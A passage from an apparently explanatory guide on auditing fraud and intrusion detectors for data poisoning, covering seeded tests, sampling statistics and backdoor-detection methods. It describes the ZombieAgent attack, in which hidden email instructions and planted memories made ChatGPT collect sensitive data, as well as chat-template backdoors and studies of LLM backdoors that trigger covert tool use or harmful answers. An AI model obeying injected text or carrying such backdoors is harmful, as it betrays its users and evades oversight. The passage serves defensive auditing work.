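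Privacy protections can also hinder an audit. Many joint systems use secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator see only the participants' combined updates. *The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (2025) points out that this hides malicious updates along with honest ones, and gives the example of a fraud model taught to ignore money laundering linked to a particular account. Defences that score each participant's updates can't work if the coordinator sees only the combined result. A bank joining such a group should ask whether anyone could later trace a bad update to its source.

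### Language-model assistants that triage alerts

A language-model assistant can read an alert, gather related evidence and suggest whether to close the alert. If its verdicts become training labels, it needs its own row in the inventory, because anyone whose text it reads may be able to influence those labels. That includes outsiders who choose an email's subject line, a file's name or a payment's reference.

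Some assistants also keep a memory of earlier cases and analysts' corrections. Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned memory takes effect without retraining, and a single false note could affect many later verdicts. For example, a note saying that one server's alerts are always false alarms could make the assistant close alerts about real attacks. Analysts can write such a note by mistake, and an adversary might get one stored by hiding instructions in text that the assistant reads.

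In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated the second route against ChatGPT with an attack called ZombieAgent, which MITRE includes among its cases. Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to the assistant. When the user asked for help with an ordinary inbox task, ChatGPT read the email and followed the instructions, although the user had never opened it. Radware also planted false memories that made ChatGPT collect sensitive information in later conversations. The demonstration shows that text from an outsider can enter an assistant's memory and affect later conversations. It doesn't show how often a triage tool would give wrong verdicts, because the attack targeted a general assistant and aimed to steal data.

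People can usually read an assistant's memory, which helps auditors. MITRE recommends recording the source of every memory update and keeping earlier versions so that a team can restore a good one. To trace the effects of a bad update, the team would also need to know which memories the assistant used for each verdict and which of those verdicts later became labels.

A team that runs its own assistant should check the model's chat template as well as its weights and memory. The template is the part of a model file that arranges text before the model receives it. MITRE describes a 2025 demonstration in which researchers hid a backdoor in the template without changing the weights, and the method worked on eighteen models.

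### How many poisoned records are enough

A source that supplies a tiny share of the data may still matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study of language models, suggests that share can be the wrong measure of a source's influence. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions.

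Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

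The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The number isn't a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that made an AI agent use a tool covertly. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and became common from about 1,000, so the count again mattered more than the share. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and didn't test whether backdoors planted early in training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive.

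How far this applies to detectors depends on how the detector learns. In the earlier logistic regression example, clean records without the marker don't change the marker's weight, which is a reason to expect something similar for backdoors. If the model trains on small batches, adding such records adds training steps without removing any that teach the backdoor, so the total update to that weight over one pass through the data stays roughly the same.

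However, a trigger in network traffic is less distinctive than a made-up phrase, because it consists of ordinary values for packet counts or timing. A larger dataset may therefore include real attacks with the same values, correctly labelled as malicious, which would counteract the poison. Correctly labelled frauds in a larger dataset may likewise counteract similar frauds that were missed.

The near-constant count doesn't hold for the centroid anomaly detector. Kloft and Laskov's limit, ν ÷ (1 − ν), is the number of adversarial events divided by the number of harmless ones. If harmless traffic doubles and adversarial traffic stays the same, the limit halves.

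Teams should therefore not treat 250 as a safety limit for a detector. A team could test whether the count or the share of poisoned records matters for a particular model by keeping a fixed set of poisoned test records in an isolated copy of the training data and varying the amount of clean data. Until then, the inventory should give both the number and the percentage of records from each source. The 0.001% that was enough for Spelter and colleagues would be 100 rows in a dataset of ten million.

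Access may still be a greater obstacle than quantity. Anthropic argues in its summary of the language-model study that attackers' main difficulty is getting their data into the training set. Attackers can often do this easily with a network sensor or a payment system, but they have more trouble getting the data labeled the way they want.

### Choosing which sources to examine first

The most urgent sources to audit are those where one party can influence both the record and its label. In the card inventory, these include payments labelled genuine by default, the contractor's cases and the model shared with other banks. Sources that supply most of the examples for one machine, merchant or type of attack come next, even if they supply few examples overall.

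For each of these, the team should write down what the people with access would want the detector to miss. An intruder on one machine would want to hide that machine's traffic, and a contributor to a threat feed might want to protect particular addresses. A contractor who labels only refund cases could hide little except refund fraud, so the team would first test how well the detector catches refund fraud.

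## Testing a detector for attack and fraud patterns it misses

Once the audit team has listed what an adversary might want to hide, it can test whether the detector misses those things. At this stage, the team looks only at the detector's inputs and verdicts.

| Test | What it measures | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rates by group | Share of known attacks or frauds flagged, by technique, channel, customer group or period | Attacks and frauds that nobody has labelled |
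| Seeded tests | Whether the detector flags attacks or frauds that the team stages | Patterns the team didn't stage, including an unknown trigger |
| Random review | Attacks or frauds among events the detector passed | Very rare patterns, and backdoors nobody has used yet |
| Comparison with another detector or later outcomes | Events the detector passed that another source identifies as harmful | Whatever both sources miss |

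### Breaking down the detection rate

A detector can have a normal overall detection rate and still miss everything in one group, so the team recalculates the rate for each technique, payment channel, customer group and week. The result depends on how finely the team divides these categories.

MITRE has staged attacks since 2018 to evaluate commercial products that monitor individual computers. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first four rounds. The security company CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage across the 20 steps of one attack, but its product raised alarms for only 37% of the 174 substeps in those steps. It had no record of 22 substeps and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm.

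A detector can record an event without treating it as suspicious. Purple-team exercises, in which testers carry out known techniques while defenders watch their own tools, measure both. The consultancy Security Risk Advisors (2026) published results from more than 160 exercises and 8,300 tests:

| Technique | Logged | Raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a stolen login ticket | 42% | 16% |
| Downloading SharePoint files in bulk | 70% | 24% |
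| Scheduling a task to keep a foothold | 66% | 27% |
| Remote control through encrypted web traffic | 47% | 10% |

The firm sells this kind of testing, and its clients may not be typical. Still, the figures suggest that large gaps are common even without poisoning.

Some fraud programmes already break down their results by customer group, usually to check fairness. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to choose which requests for advance benefit payments staff should review. According to the National Audit Office article *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department found that the model referred older claimants and non-UK nationals too often. An auditor looking for a blind spot would search the same data for groups with unusually few referrals, though these groups may simply contain little fraud.

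Any such breakdown depends on accurate labels, since missed frauds labelled legitimate don't count against a group's detection rate. It can also produce false leads by chance. If a team checks 200 groups with no blind spots, and each has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold for investigation, it should expect about ten false leads.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test avoids the labelling problem because the team stages the attack or fraud itself. The team can replay recorded traffic, run an attack tool on its own machines or submit a synthetic fraudulent payment.

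*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends writing the test plan first, running it identically on every configuration and scoring it against what the defences produced. *COHORT* (2026), which replays attacks to check security fixes, keeps the attacker's behaviour constant so that any change in the result comes from the defence. A team can use the same approach to compare a detector before and after retraining. However, a fixed script doesn't adapt as a real adversary might.

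Some attacks that a detector appears to miss were never carried out. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), language models turned threat reports into attack plans, and a testing platform ran them. The best model's plans averaged 27.3 actions, with an execution success rate of 84%, so about four actions in an average plan would have failed. Testers can check the target machine's logs to see whether an action took place.

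Synthetic frauds must also be realistic in the data the detector uses. A test payment from a new account may raise an alert because the account has no history. That alert is weak evidence that the detector would catch the same fraud on an established customer's account.

DOI OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024) describes a test in which staff of the department's inspector general spent a week copying fictitious personal data out of a cloud system. The department's defences neither blocked nor detected any of more than 100 attempts, including a final one designed to set off the alarm. The defences did block all of the dozens of attempts the same testers made to contact known malicious sites. Testing only those connections would not have revealed that the defences missed the data copying.

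Fraud programmes can run tests with fictitious applicants. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the federal health insurance marketplace approved subsidised cover for all four of GAO's fictitious applicants for 2024. For 2025, 18 of 20 still had cover in September. The tests examined the whole application process rather than a trained model, and GAO cautions that the results can't be generalised to everyone enrolled.

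Results also depend on who runs the product. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* reports that eleven companies took part and several advertised 100% detection. Techzine puts the average close to 100% but notes that weaker participants had left. A year earlier, two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attacks.

Picus Security, which sells attack simulation, found far lower rates. In its analysis of more than 160 million simulated attacks in the first half of 2025, fewer than one in seven triggered an alert, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs*. Picus has a commercial interest in finding gaps, as vendors do in reporting perfect scores, and the two sets of attacks differed.

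In Picus's 2026 data, performance problems accounted for 49% of detection-rule failures and log collection problems for 41%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*. When a detector misses a test, an auditor should therefore first check that it received the data.

### How many tests are enough

Let p be the probability that the detector misses a given test. If the team runs n independent tests, the chance of at least one miss is

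1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. The same formula works for random reviews, where p is the share of passed events that are really attacks or frauds.

| Check | p | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests of one pattern | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Reviews in a well-chosen group | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| Reviews of all passed payments | 1 in 20,000 | 59,914 |

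For small values of p, n is roughly 3 ÷ p.

If the detector flags all 59 tests of a pattern, the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate for that pattern is below 5%, though it may not be zero. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% or higher would flag all 59 less than 5% of the time. With one miss in 59, the upper limit rises to about 7.8%. A team that plans to allow one miss needs 93 tests to show a miss rate below 5% with the same confidence.

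The calculation assumes that every test has the same chance of a miss and that no result affects another. Replaying one recording 59 times doesn't meet this condition, because a fixed model produces the same output for the same input. The tests need to vary as real attacks do, for example in machine, time, tool or amount, and the result applies only to the range of variation tested. Random reviews have a similar problem if many of the payments come from the same card or group of fraudsters.

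A team that checks several patterns also needs more tests for each one. To have 95% confidence in the results for 20 patterns together, it can allow each pattern a 0.25% chance of error, which raises the number of tests per pattern from 59 to 117.

### Why a backdoored model can do well in seeded tests

In the earlier logistic regression example, an attack scored +4 without the marker and −3 with it. A team could stage 59 varied attacks without the marker, see the model flag them all, and correctly conclude that it rarely misses such attacks. The model would still let through nearly every attack with the marker.

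Varying the staged attacks helps only if at least one happens to contain the trigger. If one staged attack in 100 contains it by accident, a set of 59 has about a 45% chance of including at least one, and the most likely sign would be a single miss that looks like ordinary error. The team should save the exact input from every miss, because a later search of its features may reveal a trigger.

Seeded tests are better at finding gaps that need no trigger, such as a poisoned backbone route or a common type of refund fraud that the bank keeps mislabelling.

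### Random review of what the detector passed

Random review of events the system let through can find patterns that nobody thought to test. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that calculating a detection rate also requires examining such events, because that is the only direct way to estimate the number of misses.

Finding missed fraud by reviewing passed payments takes a lot of time. If one passed payment in 20,000 is a missed fraud and each review takes ten minutes, reviewers would need 10,000 hours to check 60,000 payments and would find about three frauds.

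If reviewers wrongly call one genuine payment in 1,000 fraudulent, those 60,000 reviews produce about 60 false findings alongside the three real ones, so each suspected fraud needs a second check. If reviewers recognise only half of the frauds they see, the team needs about 120,000 reviews to have the same chance of finding one.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has sampled content at Pinterest every day for over a year. A language model labels the samples for less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and people check its accuracy. Payments are harder to label this way because a fraudulent payment may look exactly like a genuine one until someone calls the cardholder, whereas a reviewer can often see that an image breaks a rule.

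#### Weighted samples

Pinterest's system also needs fewer labels because it samples risky content more often. It weights each item by its number of views and a model's risk score, then corrects the estimate for the unequal chances of selection. A small constant in the weight gives all items some chance of selection, even those with very low risk scores.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines such weights with sampling from separate groups. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the mean squared error of the estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling, with 100 labels each. In another test, on breast cancer data, poorly chosen weights alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups corrected this.

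The detector's own scores are a poor basis for choosing which events to check for a suspected blind spot, because the events it wrongly passes may have the lowest scores. If the chance of selection is proportional to the score, a payment scored 0.01 is 50 times less likely to be selected than one scored 0.5. The randomised strategy in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* has the same weakness because it selects insurance claims in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. A team can instead use scores from an independent model and choose part of the sample completely at random.

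#### Old reviews

A review shows how the detector performed when the event occurred. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. If α is the highest acceptable share of fraud among approved payments and ρ is the largest rise that could have occurred since the reviewed payments, then a sample with no frauds must have at least this size:

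n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − (α − ρ))

Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. If the reviewed payments are new, 598 clean reviews are needed. If the payments are a month old on average, 748 are needed, and at four months, 2,995. At five months, no number is enough, because the rate could have risen by 0.5 percentage points since the payments were made.

Poisoning makes even this optimistic. Retraining on poisoned data can suddenly create a blind spot, so a limit that assumes gradual change isn't credible across model versions. The count should restart with each new version.

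Deng also simulated random audits on public data to find how many to run. On a set of online payments with a three-day delay before labels arrived, people had the fewest payments to review, 23.2% of the total, when 10% were randomly audited. At 5%, the evidence justified fewer automatic approvals, so total reviews rose to 27.0%. At 30%, the additional audits raised the total to 37.6%. The best rate was different for payments data from another source, so 10% isn't a general rule.

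#### Control groups in practice

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record published in December 2025, describes a live system that sends staff both high-risk requests and a stratified random control group. Staff don't see a risk rating or know that a model made the referral, so the model's rating can't influence them. In 2024/25, the model was around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as the random sample.

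That comparison shows that the model is useful, but not which frauds it misses. DWP estimates fraud and error on advances at between £0m and £60m a year, a range too wide to reveal a small gap in what the model detects. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a January 2026 letter, DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion.

Payment companies use a different kind of control group. The payment processor Adyen, in *Control traffic*, describes letting a very small random share of payments through whatever their risk assessment, to show what would have happened to payments it would normally block. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that blocked payments otherwise give no feedback. In a 2018 PyData talk, the payment company Stripe warned that training new models only on payments it had let through would make them "forget"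 how to detect the fraud it was blocking.

A control group lets a team compare old and new models on payments whose outcomes didn't depend on the detector's decision. But Adyen's control group excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments from high-risk countries and payments that several refusals in a row have already stopped. Adyen also keeps control payments out of manual review, so fraud that no customer disputes will look legitimate.

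### Comparing verdicts with other evidence

A second detector trained on data from different sources is unlikely to share the first one's blind spot, so reviewers can use it to find attacks and fraud that the first one probably missed.

The comparison has to cover individual events, because totals can hide misses of events that the detector used to catch. *STRAL* (2026) tested ways of updating a model that screens security alerts. In one comparison, the overall detection rate rose because the updated model caught 3,000 malicious events that the original had missed, but it also missed 2,328 that the original had caught. Nobody had poisoned this model, but an auditor would group those 2,328 missed events by technique, machine and source to see whether they shared a pattern.

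Auditors can also compare the detector's past alerts with attacks and fraud discovered later. Suppose a company learns of 40 intrusions from customers, police and examinations of infected machines, and the detector had flagged 30 of them. Its estimated detection rate is 75%. That estimate will be too high if those sources were more likely to uncover intrusions the detector flagged than ones it missed, for example because investigators found some by following its alerts.

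Incident reports and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments) leave out harm that nobody notices, so a drop in them is weak evidence that a detector has improved. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the amount of harmful content in random samples.

### Choosing where to look

Suppose 20 missed frauds are hidden among 400,000 passed payments, a rate of one in 20,000. If the team can narrow the search to 4,000 payments that contain all 20, the rate becomes one in 200, and 598 reviews are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one fraud.

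Analysts can often suggest such a group because they know which merchants attract refund fraud, which machines produce odd traffic and which alerts their colleagues close in bulk. The data inventory also shows groups for which one party supplied many of the records or labels.

The team can find other patterns to test by comparing the suspect model with an independent one. The most useful events are those that the suspect model confidently passes and the independent model flags. Many of these will be the independent model's false alarms, so the team should review a random sample from each cluster of disagreements rather than only the most striking cases.

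A sudden drop in alerts is a third lead. If a technique normally raises about 40 alerts a week but raises only five in the week after a model update, the drop is unlikely to be chance. The attackers may have stopped, a sensor may have failed, or the new model may no longer recognise the technique. A seeded test can help separate these explanations. If the staged attack appears in the detector's input but raises no alert, neither missing data nor a lack of attacks can explain the missing alert.

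Some groups will look suspicious by chance, so any group chosen for that reason needs to be tested again on new events. A clean result in one group also gives no information about the others.

### Running the tests safely

The inspector general's test at the Department of the Interior is a useful model for work near live systems. The inspector general's office generated fictitious personal records that looked valid to the security tools. The department supplied a copy of the system with the same data and security controls, so the tests couldn't disrupt operations. Rules of engagement, agreed beforehand, limited what the testers could do and let the department cut off their access. The testers used an ordinary account, installed no malware and watched the security logs throughout.

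Testing on a copy of the detector is safest, but the copy may differ from the live system in ways that matter, for example by running an old model version or lacking a data feed. For a live test, a small group outside the team that handles alerts should know the schedule and be able to stop the test. Fraud tests should use accounts the bank controls, capped amounts and payments it can reverse. Approvals can cost real money. In GAO's test, subsidies for the 18 fictitious people still enrolled came to over $10,000 a month.

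Records of staged attacks also have to stay out of the training data. If records are labelled benign by default, a staged attack that raises no alert enters the training data as benign. One that raises an alert can get the same label if an analyst learns that it was a test and closes the case as harmless. If these records also carry a test tag in a field the model reads, the team may accidentally train a backdoor into the model, with the tag as its trigger.

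Labelling the records as malicious may also teach the model to recognise the testers' machines or accounts. It may then do well in later tests without getting better at catching real attacks. A team that trains on staged attacks should test on a separate set, run from different machines and accounts.

The team should therefore record each test's time, accounts and connection identifiers in a list that the detector can't read, and remove the matching records before every training run. If one row summarises many connections, the team has to remove the whole row. Anomaly baselines and customer histories may update within minutes, so the team also needs to exclude the tests from those or restore the earlier versions afterwards. Before training, someone should search the final dataset for the listed identifiers and confirm that none remain.

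## Inspecting the model and telling poisoning from ordinary error

Testing shows which attacks a detector misses. A team with unlimited queries and access to the model's weights and training data can also look for the features that lead to those misses and judge whether poisoning is the likely cause.

### The size of the search

A missed attack is the best place to start. The auditor finds a similar attack that the model caught and copies its values into the missed attack, one feature at a time, until the model raises an alert. With 80 features, this takes at most 80 tests. If no single feature triggers an alert, there are 80 × 79 ÷ 2 = 3,160 pairs to try.

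An auditor who has no example of a missed attack must also guess the trigger's values. With 20 candidate values for each of the 80 features, there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 single-feature changes. Each of the 3,160 pairs of features has 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of values, for a total of 1,264,000 two-feature changes. The times below assume that the auditor applies each change to 1,000 known attacks and that the model scores a million flows a second.

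| Features in the trigger | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 1,264,000 | 21 minutes |
| 3 | 657 million | 8 days |
| 4 | 253 billion | 8 years |

Searching pairs of features is therefore manageable for a small, fast model, but a trigger can easily involve more than two. In the packet experiments by Chathoth and Lee, extra packets shifted many of the detector's statistics at once. These links between features also make many of the combinations in the table impossible. For example, a flow can't double its packet count while its duration and packets per second stay the same. An auditor can shorten the search by varying what a sender can do, such as adding packets or delaying replies, and recomputing all the features each time.

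Computing time is often the smaller problem. Many of these changes will also get attacks past a model that nobody has poisoned.

### Comparing the model with a trusted reference

Spelter and colleagues, who planted backdoors with very few poisoned records, also developed a way to find the feature that carries the trigger. They used a neural network with five hidden layers and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of network flows with over 80 features.

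Their search takes known attacks and changes one feature at a time, in three ways:

- *Shift* adds the same amount to the feature in every flow.
- *Override* sets the feature to the same value in every flow.
- *Sampling* replaces it with values drawn from benign flows.

For each feature, the search records the smallest change that makes a chosen share of the attacks, such as 80%, pass as benign. It also records the highest success rate that any of the three methods reached.

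These results can mislead if the auditor looks only at the suspect model. In one test, Spelter and colleagues poisoned the backward packet rate, the number of packets per second returning to the machine that opened the connection. When they ranked features by the smallest change needed, the poisoned one came 21st. It needed a change of 4.0 on the normalised scale, compared with less than 0.5 for a measure of variation in the gaps between outgoing packets. Clean models also depend heavily on some features, so a small change in one of those features can hide an attack.

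The researchers therefore ran the same search on a reference model with the same design. They trained it by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, using a small set of records they assumed to be clean. A team's data inventory should show which of its own records it could use this way.

For each feature i, the comparison gives two differences:

- d<sub>i</sub> = the difference between the two models in the smallest change needed
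- a<sub>i</sub> = the difference between the two models in the highest success rate

Dividing each by the largest such difference for any feature gives D<sub>i</sub> and A<sub>i</sub>, which run from 0 to 1. The drift score combines them:

Score<sub>i</sub> = (D<sub>i</sub> + A<sub>i</sub> + √(D<sub>i</sub>² + A<sub>i</sub>²)) ÷ 3

When the researchers poisoned flow duration, for example, the smallest change needed differed by 5.80 between the models. No other feature differed by more, so D = 1. The success rates differed by 0.1625, and the largest difference for any feature was 0.1850, so A = 0.88. The score is (1 + 0.88 + 1.33) ÷ 3 = 1.07, well above the second-highest score of 0.67.

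The backward packet rate, which had ranked 21st, scored 0.986 and came first when it was the poisoned feature. But when the researchers poisoned the total time between backward packets, that feature came second with 0.889, behind the backward packet rate with 0.914. Both features depend on the timing of the same packets. In the second case, an auditor who checked only the top feature would have blamed the wrong one, but would have found the poisoned feature by checking the top few.

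The score also doesn't show whether a backdoor exists. If the two models differ at all, even if both are clean, at least one feature has D = 1 or A = 1, and its score is at least (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. To get around this, an auditor can train several reference models from different random starting points and compare them with one another. The raw differences between them show how much clean models vary, and a feature on which the suspect model differs from them by much more deserves attention.

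The flow-duration result shows that even a clean model can be very sensitive to this feature. If the backdoor worked nearly every time, a gap of 0.1625 means that changing the duration alone also fooled the reference model about 84% of the time. The suspect model stood out mainly because it needed a change of a very different size.

Spelter and colleagues also planted triggers that used two features. Two packet rates that were weak triggers on their own worked almost every time when combined, even at the lowest levels of poisoning. They don't report drift scores for these models, so it is unclear whether a search that changes one feature at a time would have found both features.

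### How few flows it took, and what pruning did

Once the auditor has a likely trigger, pruning can test and may disable it. Spelter and colleagues compared the signals inside the network with and without the trigger and ranked the neurons by how much they contributed to the backdoor. They switched off the highest-ranked neurons in turn until the attack success rate fell below a set limit, then trained the model briefly on new, clean data.

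The results below are for brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries one password after another.

| Training data poisoned | Poisoned flows per million | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

In this test, a backdoor planted with ten poisoned flows per million worked about a quarter of the time, and one planted with fifty per million worked every time. Triggers based on timing generally needed fewer poisoned flows than those based on packet rates.

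Pruning almost removed the backdoor at four of the five levels but left a 26% success rate at 0.005%. Spelter and colleagues point out that this was the lowest level at which the original backdoor always worked, but they don't explain why that would make the backdoor harder to remove. They give one figure per level, so the 26% could be due to chance. Either way, a team that prunes a model has to measure the backdoor's success rate again afterwards.

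### Grouping flows by what made them look harmless

Høyheim and colleagues developed a method that needs no trusted data. It examines flows that the model has classified as benign and looks for a group that passed for an unusual reason.

The method relies on a property of many neural networks, in which each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on. For any one flow, such a network reduces to a weighted sum of the features. The contribution of feature j to the verdict on flow i is

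φ<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>ij</sub>

where x<sub>ij</sub> is the feature's value and β<sub>ij</sub> is its weight for that flow. If a trigger decides the verdict, the trigger's features should contribute in much the same way every time, while other benign verdicts should have more varied reasons. The method therefore clusters the flows by their contributions and compares each cluster with the largest one, feature by feature.

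To test this, the researchers trained a detector with 121 features on nearly two million flows from simulated attacks on a small company. Their trigger was the packets' time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets don't circulate forever. The highest value in a normal flow was between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the data, half of it malicious, and relabelled those malicious flows as benign.

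The flows judged benign formed two clusters. All 3,233 flows in the smaller cluster had a time-to-live of 66, compared with three of the 38,642 in the larger one. Time-to-live was also the feature whose contributions differed most between the clusters. An analyst would find this suspicious because time-to-live normally has little to do with whether traffic is malicious.

The researchers then removed the connections that carried the trigger from the time-to-live input into the network, without retraining the model.

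| | Malicious flows detected, no trigger | Malicious flows detected, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature trigger, before removal | 91.34% | 5.19% |
| One-feature trigger, after removal | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two-feature trigger, before removal | 90.91% | 0.00% |
| Two-feature trigger, after removal | 90.91% | 90.48% |

The two-feature trigger also set the lowest time-to-live in the flow to 61. This trigger was harder to isolate because 430 of the 3,573 flows carrying it ended up in the larger cluster. Høyheim and colleagues suggest the method may be less reliable when a trigger uses several features.

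These results come from one synthetic dataset, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. A time-to-live of 66 never occurred in the clean data, so counting values would also have exposed that trigger. A trigger made of ordinary values, like the clean-label one that escaped clustering in Chathoth and Lee's experiments, would be a harder test.

The method also needs data that contains the trigger. A team that has kept its training records should have some, because the poisoned records are among them. A team using a vendor's model may have none until someone uses the backdoor. The comparison with a reference model needs trusted data instead of examples of the trigger.

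Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from features that happen to be correlated. It finds a group of flows that the detector let through for an odd reason, but someone still has to work out what that reason is.

### Shortcuts in clean data

Time-to-live could also have stood out in an unpoisoned model. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) examined published models with Trustee, a tool that imitates a model's classifications with a decision tree small enough for a person to read. One intrusion detector, trained on the public dataset CIC-IDS-2017, had an F1 score of 0.999. The tree showed that this detector separated benign traffic from attacks largely by time-to-live.

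The cause was how the dataset's creators had collected the traffic. Attacks came from machines outside the network and benign traffic from machines inside it, so their packets arrived with different counts. The attacking machines' operating systems also started the count at different values. The model had learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers in the training data for reasons unrelated to the attack.

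Jacobs and colleagues removed the time-to-live and other prominent features and retrained the model repeatedly, until only one set of optional header fields was left. The model still scored 0.990, because those fields also contained shortcuts. On real traffic from a university campus, the original model detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

Another example looks even more like a backdoor. Heartbleed is an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. A model trained on the same dataset detected it perfectly in the standard test by relying on the size of the server's largest reply. The total time between replies separated the attacks almost as well, because the attacker in the dataset had never closed the connection. Jacobs and colleagues ran 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the server replied, and the model missed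 all of them. An auditor who knew only that closing the connection always hid the attack could reasonably suspect a planted trigger.

A readable tree works well for exposing shortcuts like these, which affect a large share of verdicts. It is less suited to finding a rare backdoor, because it can match 99% of a model's verdicts and still leave out a rule that applies to one flow in a thousand.

Shortcuts are common in public intrusion data. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, found questionable design choices in all seven of the widely used datasets they examined. In one, UNSW-NB15, protocol and time-to-live features alone separated attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. When the researchers changed those features and the related timing in the attack records, every model they tried classified every attack as benign. A 100% evasion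 rate therefore doesn't prove that a model contains a backdoor.

Comparing the suspect model with a reference model may not show whether a blind spot comes from poisoning or ordinary error. The comparison won't reveal a shortcut that was in both models' training data, and if the shortcut was only in the suspect model's data, it will look like a backdoor.

The flaws also affect how to read the pruning results. Flood and colleagues found that the attackers in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 aimed all of one brute-force attack and part of another at closed ports, which produced many nearly identical flows. A model may need very few poisoned examples to learn an exception for attacks that hardly vary, so the flow counts in the table could be too low for a real network. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* reports errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both this dataset and CIC-IDS-2017.

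The problem extends beyond intrusion detection. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found widespread mistakes in the design and evaluation of machine-learning security systems. An auditor who finds a strange rule in a detector should expect to find an innocent explanation fairly often.

### Drift, wrong labels and rare attacks

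Other ordinary causes can produce the same symptoms as poisoning, but experiments can separate some of them.

*Concept drift.* The auditor runs the current model and its earlier versions on the same missed attacks. If the earlier versions miss them too, the latest retraining didn't create the gap, and the attackers may have changed their methods. If only the current version misses them, the latest retraining did create the gap, but the cause could still be drift rather than poisoning. For example, if a company adopts a backup service that sends large files out every night, a model retrained on this traffic may become less likely to flag stolen data leaving the network in the same way.

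Automated drift detectors can help with this, but they can also learn shortcuts. Flood and colleagues retested CADE, a tool designed to recognise unfamiliar kinds of attack. When they removed the timestamps from the data, its F1 score on one brute-force attack fell from 0.87 to 0.12. Each attack in the dataset took place within a short period, so CADE had been able to identify it from the time of day.

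Honest labelling mistakes, like missed fraud, can also create a blind spot. Flood and colleagues found whole stages of an intrusion labelled as benign traffic in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. The auditor can find the training records most similar to the missed attacks and have someone relabel them without seeing the original labels.

*Rare attacks.* The training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn the attack. In the dataset behind the Heartbleed result, the quarter set aside for testing contained just three Heartbleed flows. If adding varied, correctly labelled examples fixes the blind spot, a lack of examples is a plausible cause, but poisoning is still possible because enough correct examples can also outweigh poisoned ones.

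Retraining without the suspect records gives stronger evidence. Suppose the current model misses 57 of 60 staged attacks that carry a certain marker, and the auditor suspects 40 benign-labelled records that contain it. The team trains five models on an isolated copy without those 40 records, and another five without 40 other benign records chosen at random. If the first five models miss about three attacks each and the other five still miss about 57 each, the suspect records caused the gap.

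The experiment can't show why those records were there. An analyst's mistaken rule for closing alerts could have added 40 wrong labels just as easily as an attacker could. If the gap remains, poisoning is still possible, because the auditor may have found only some of the poisoned records.

### Weighing the evidence

| Question | Sign of deliberate poisoning | Sign of ordinary error | What can settle it |
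|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deciding feature make sense? | It has no connection with the attack or with how the team collected the data | A known quirk of the network or dataset explains it | Domain knowledge, though an adversary can exploit a real quirk |
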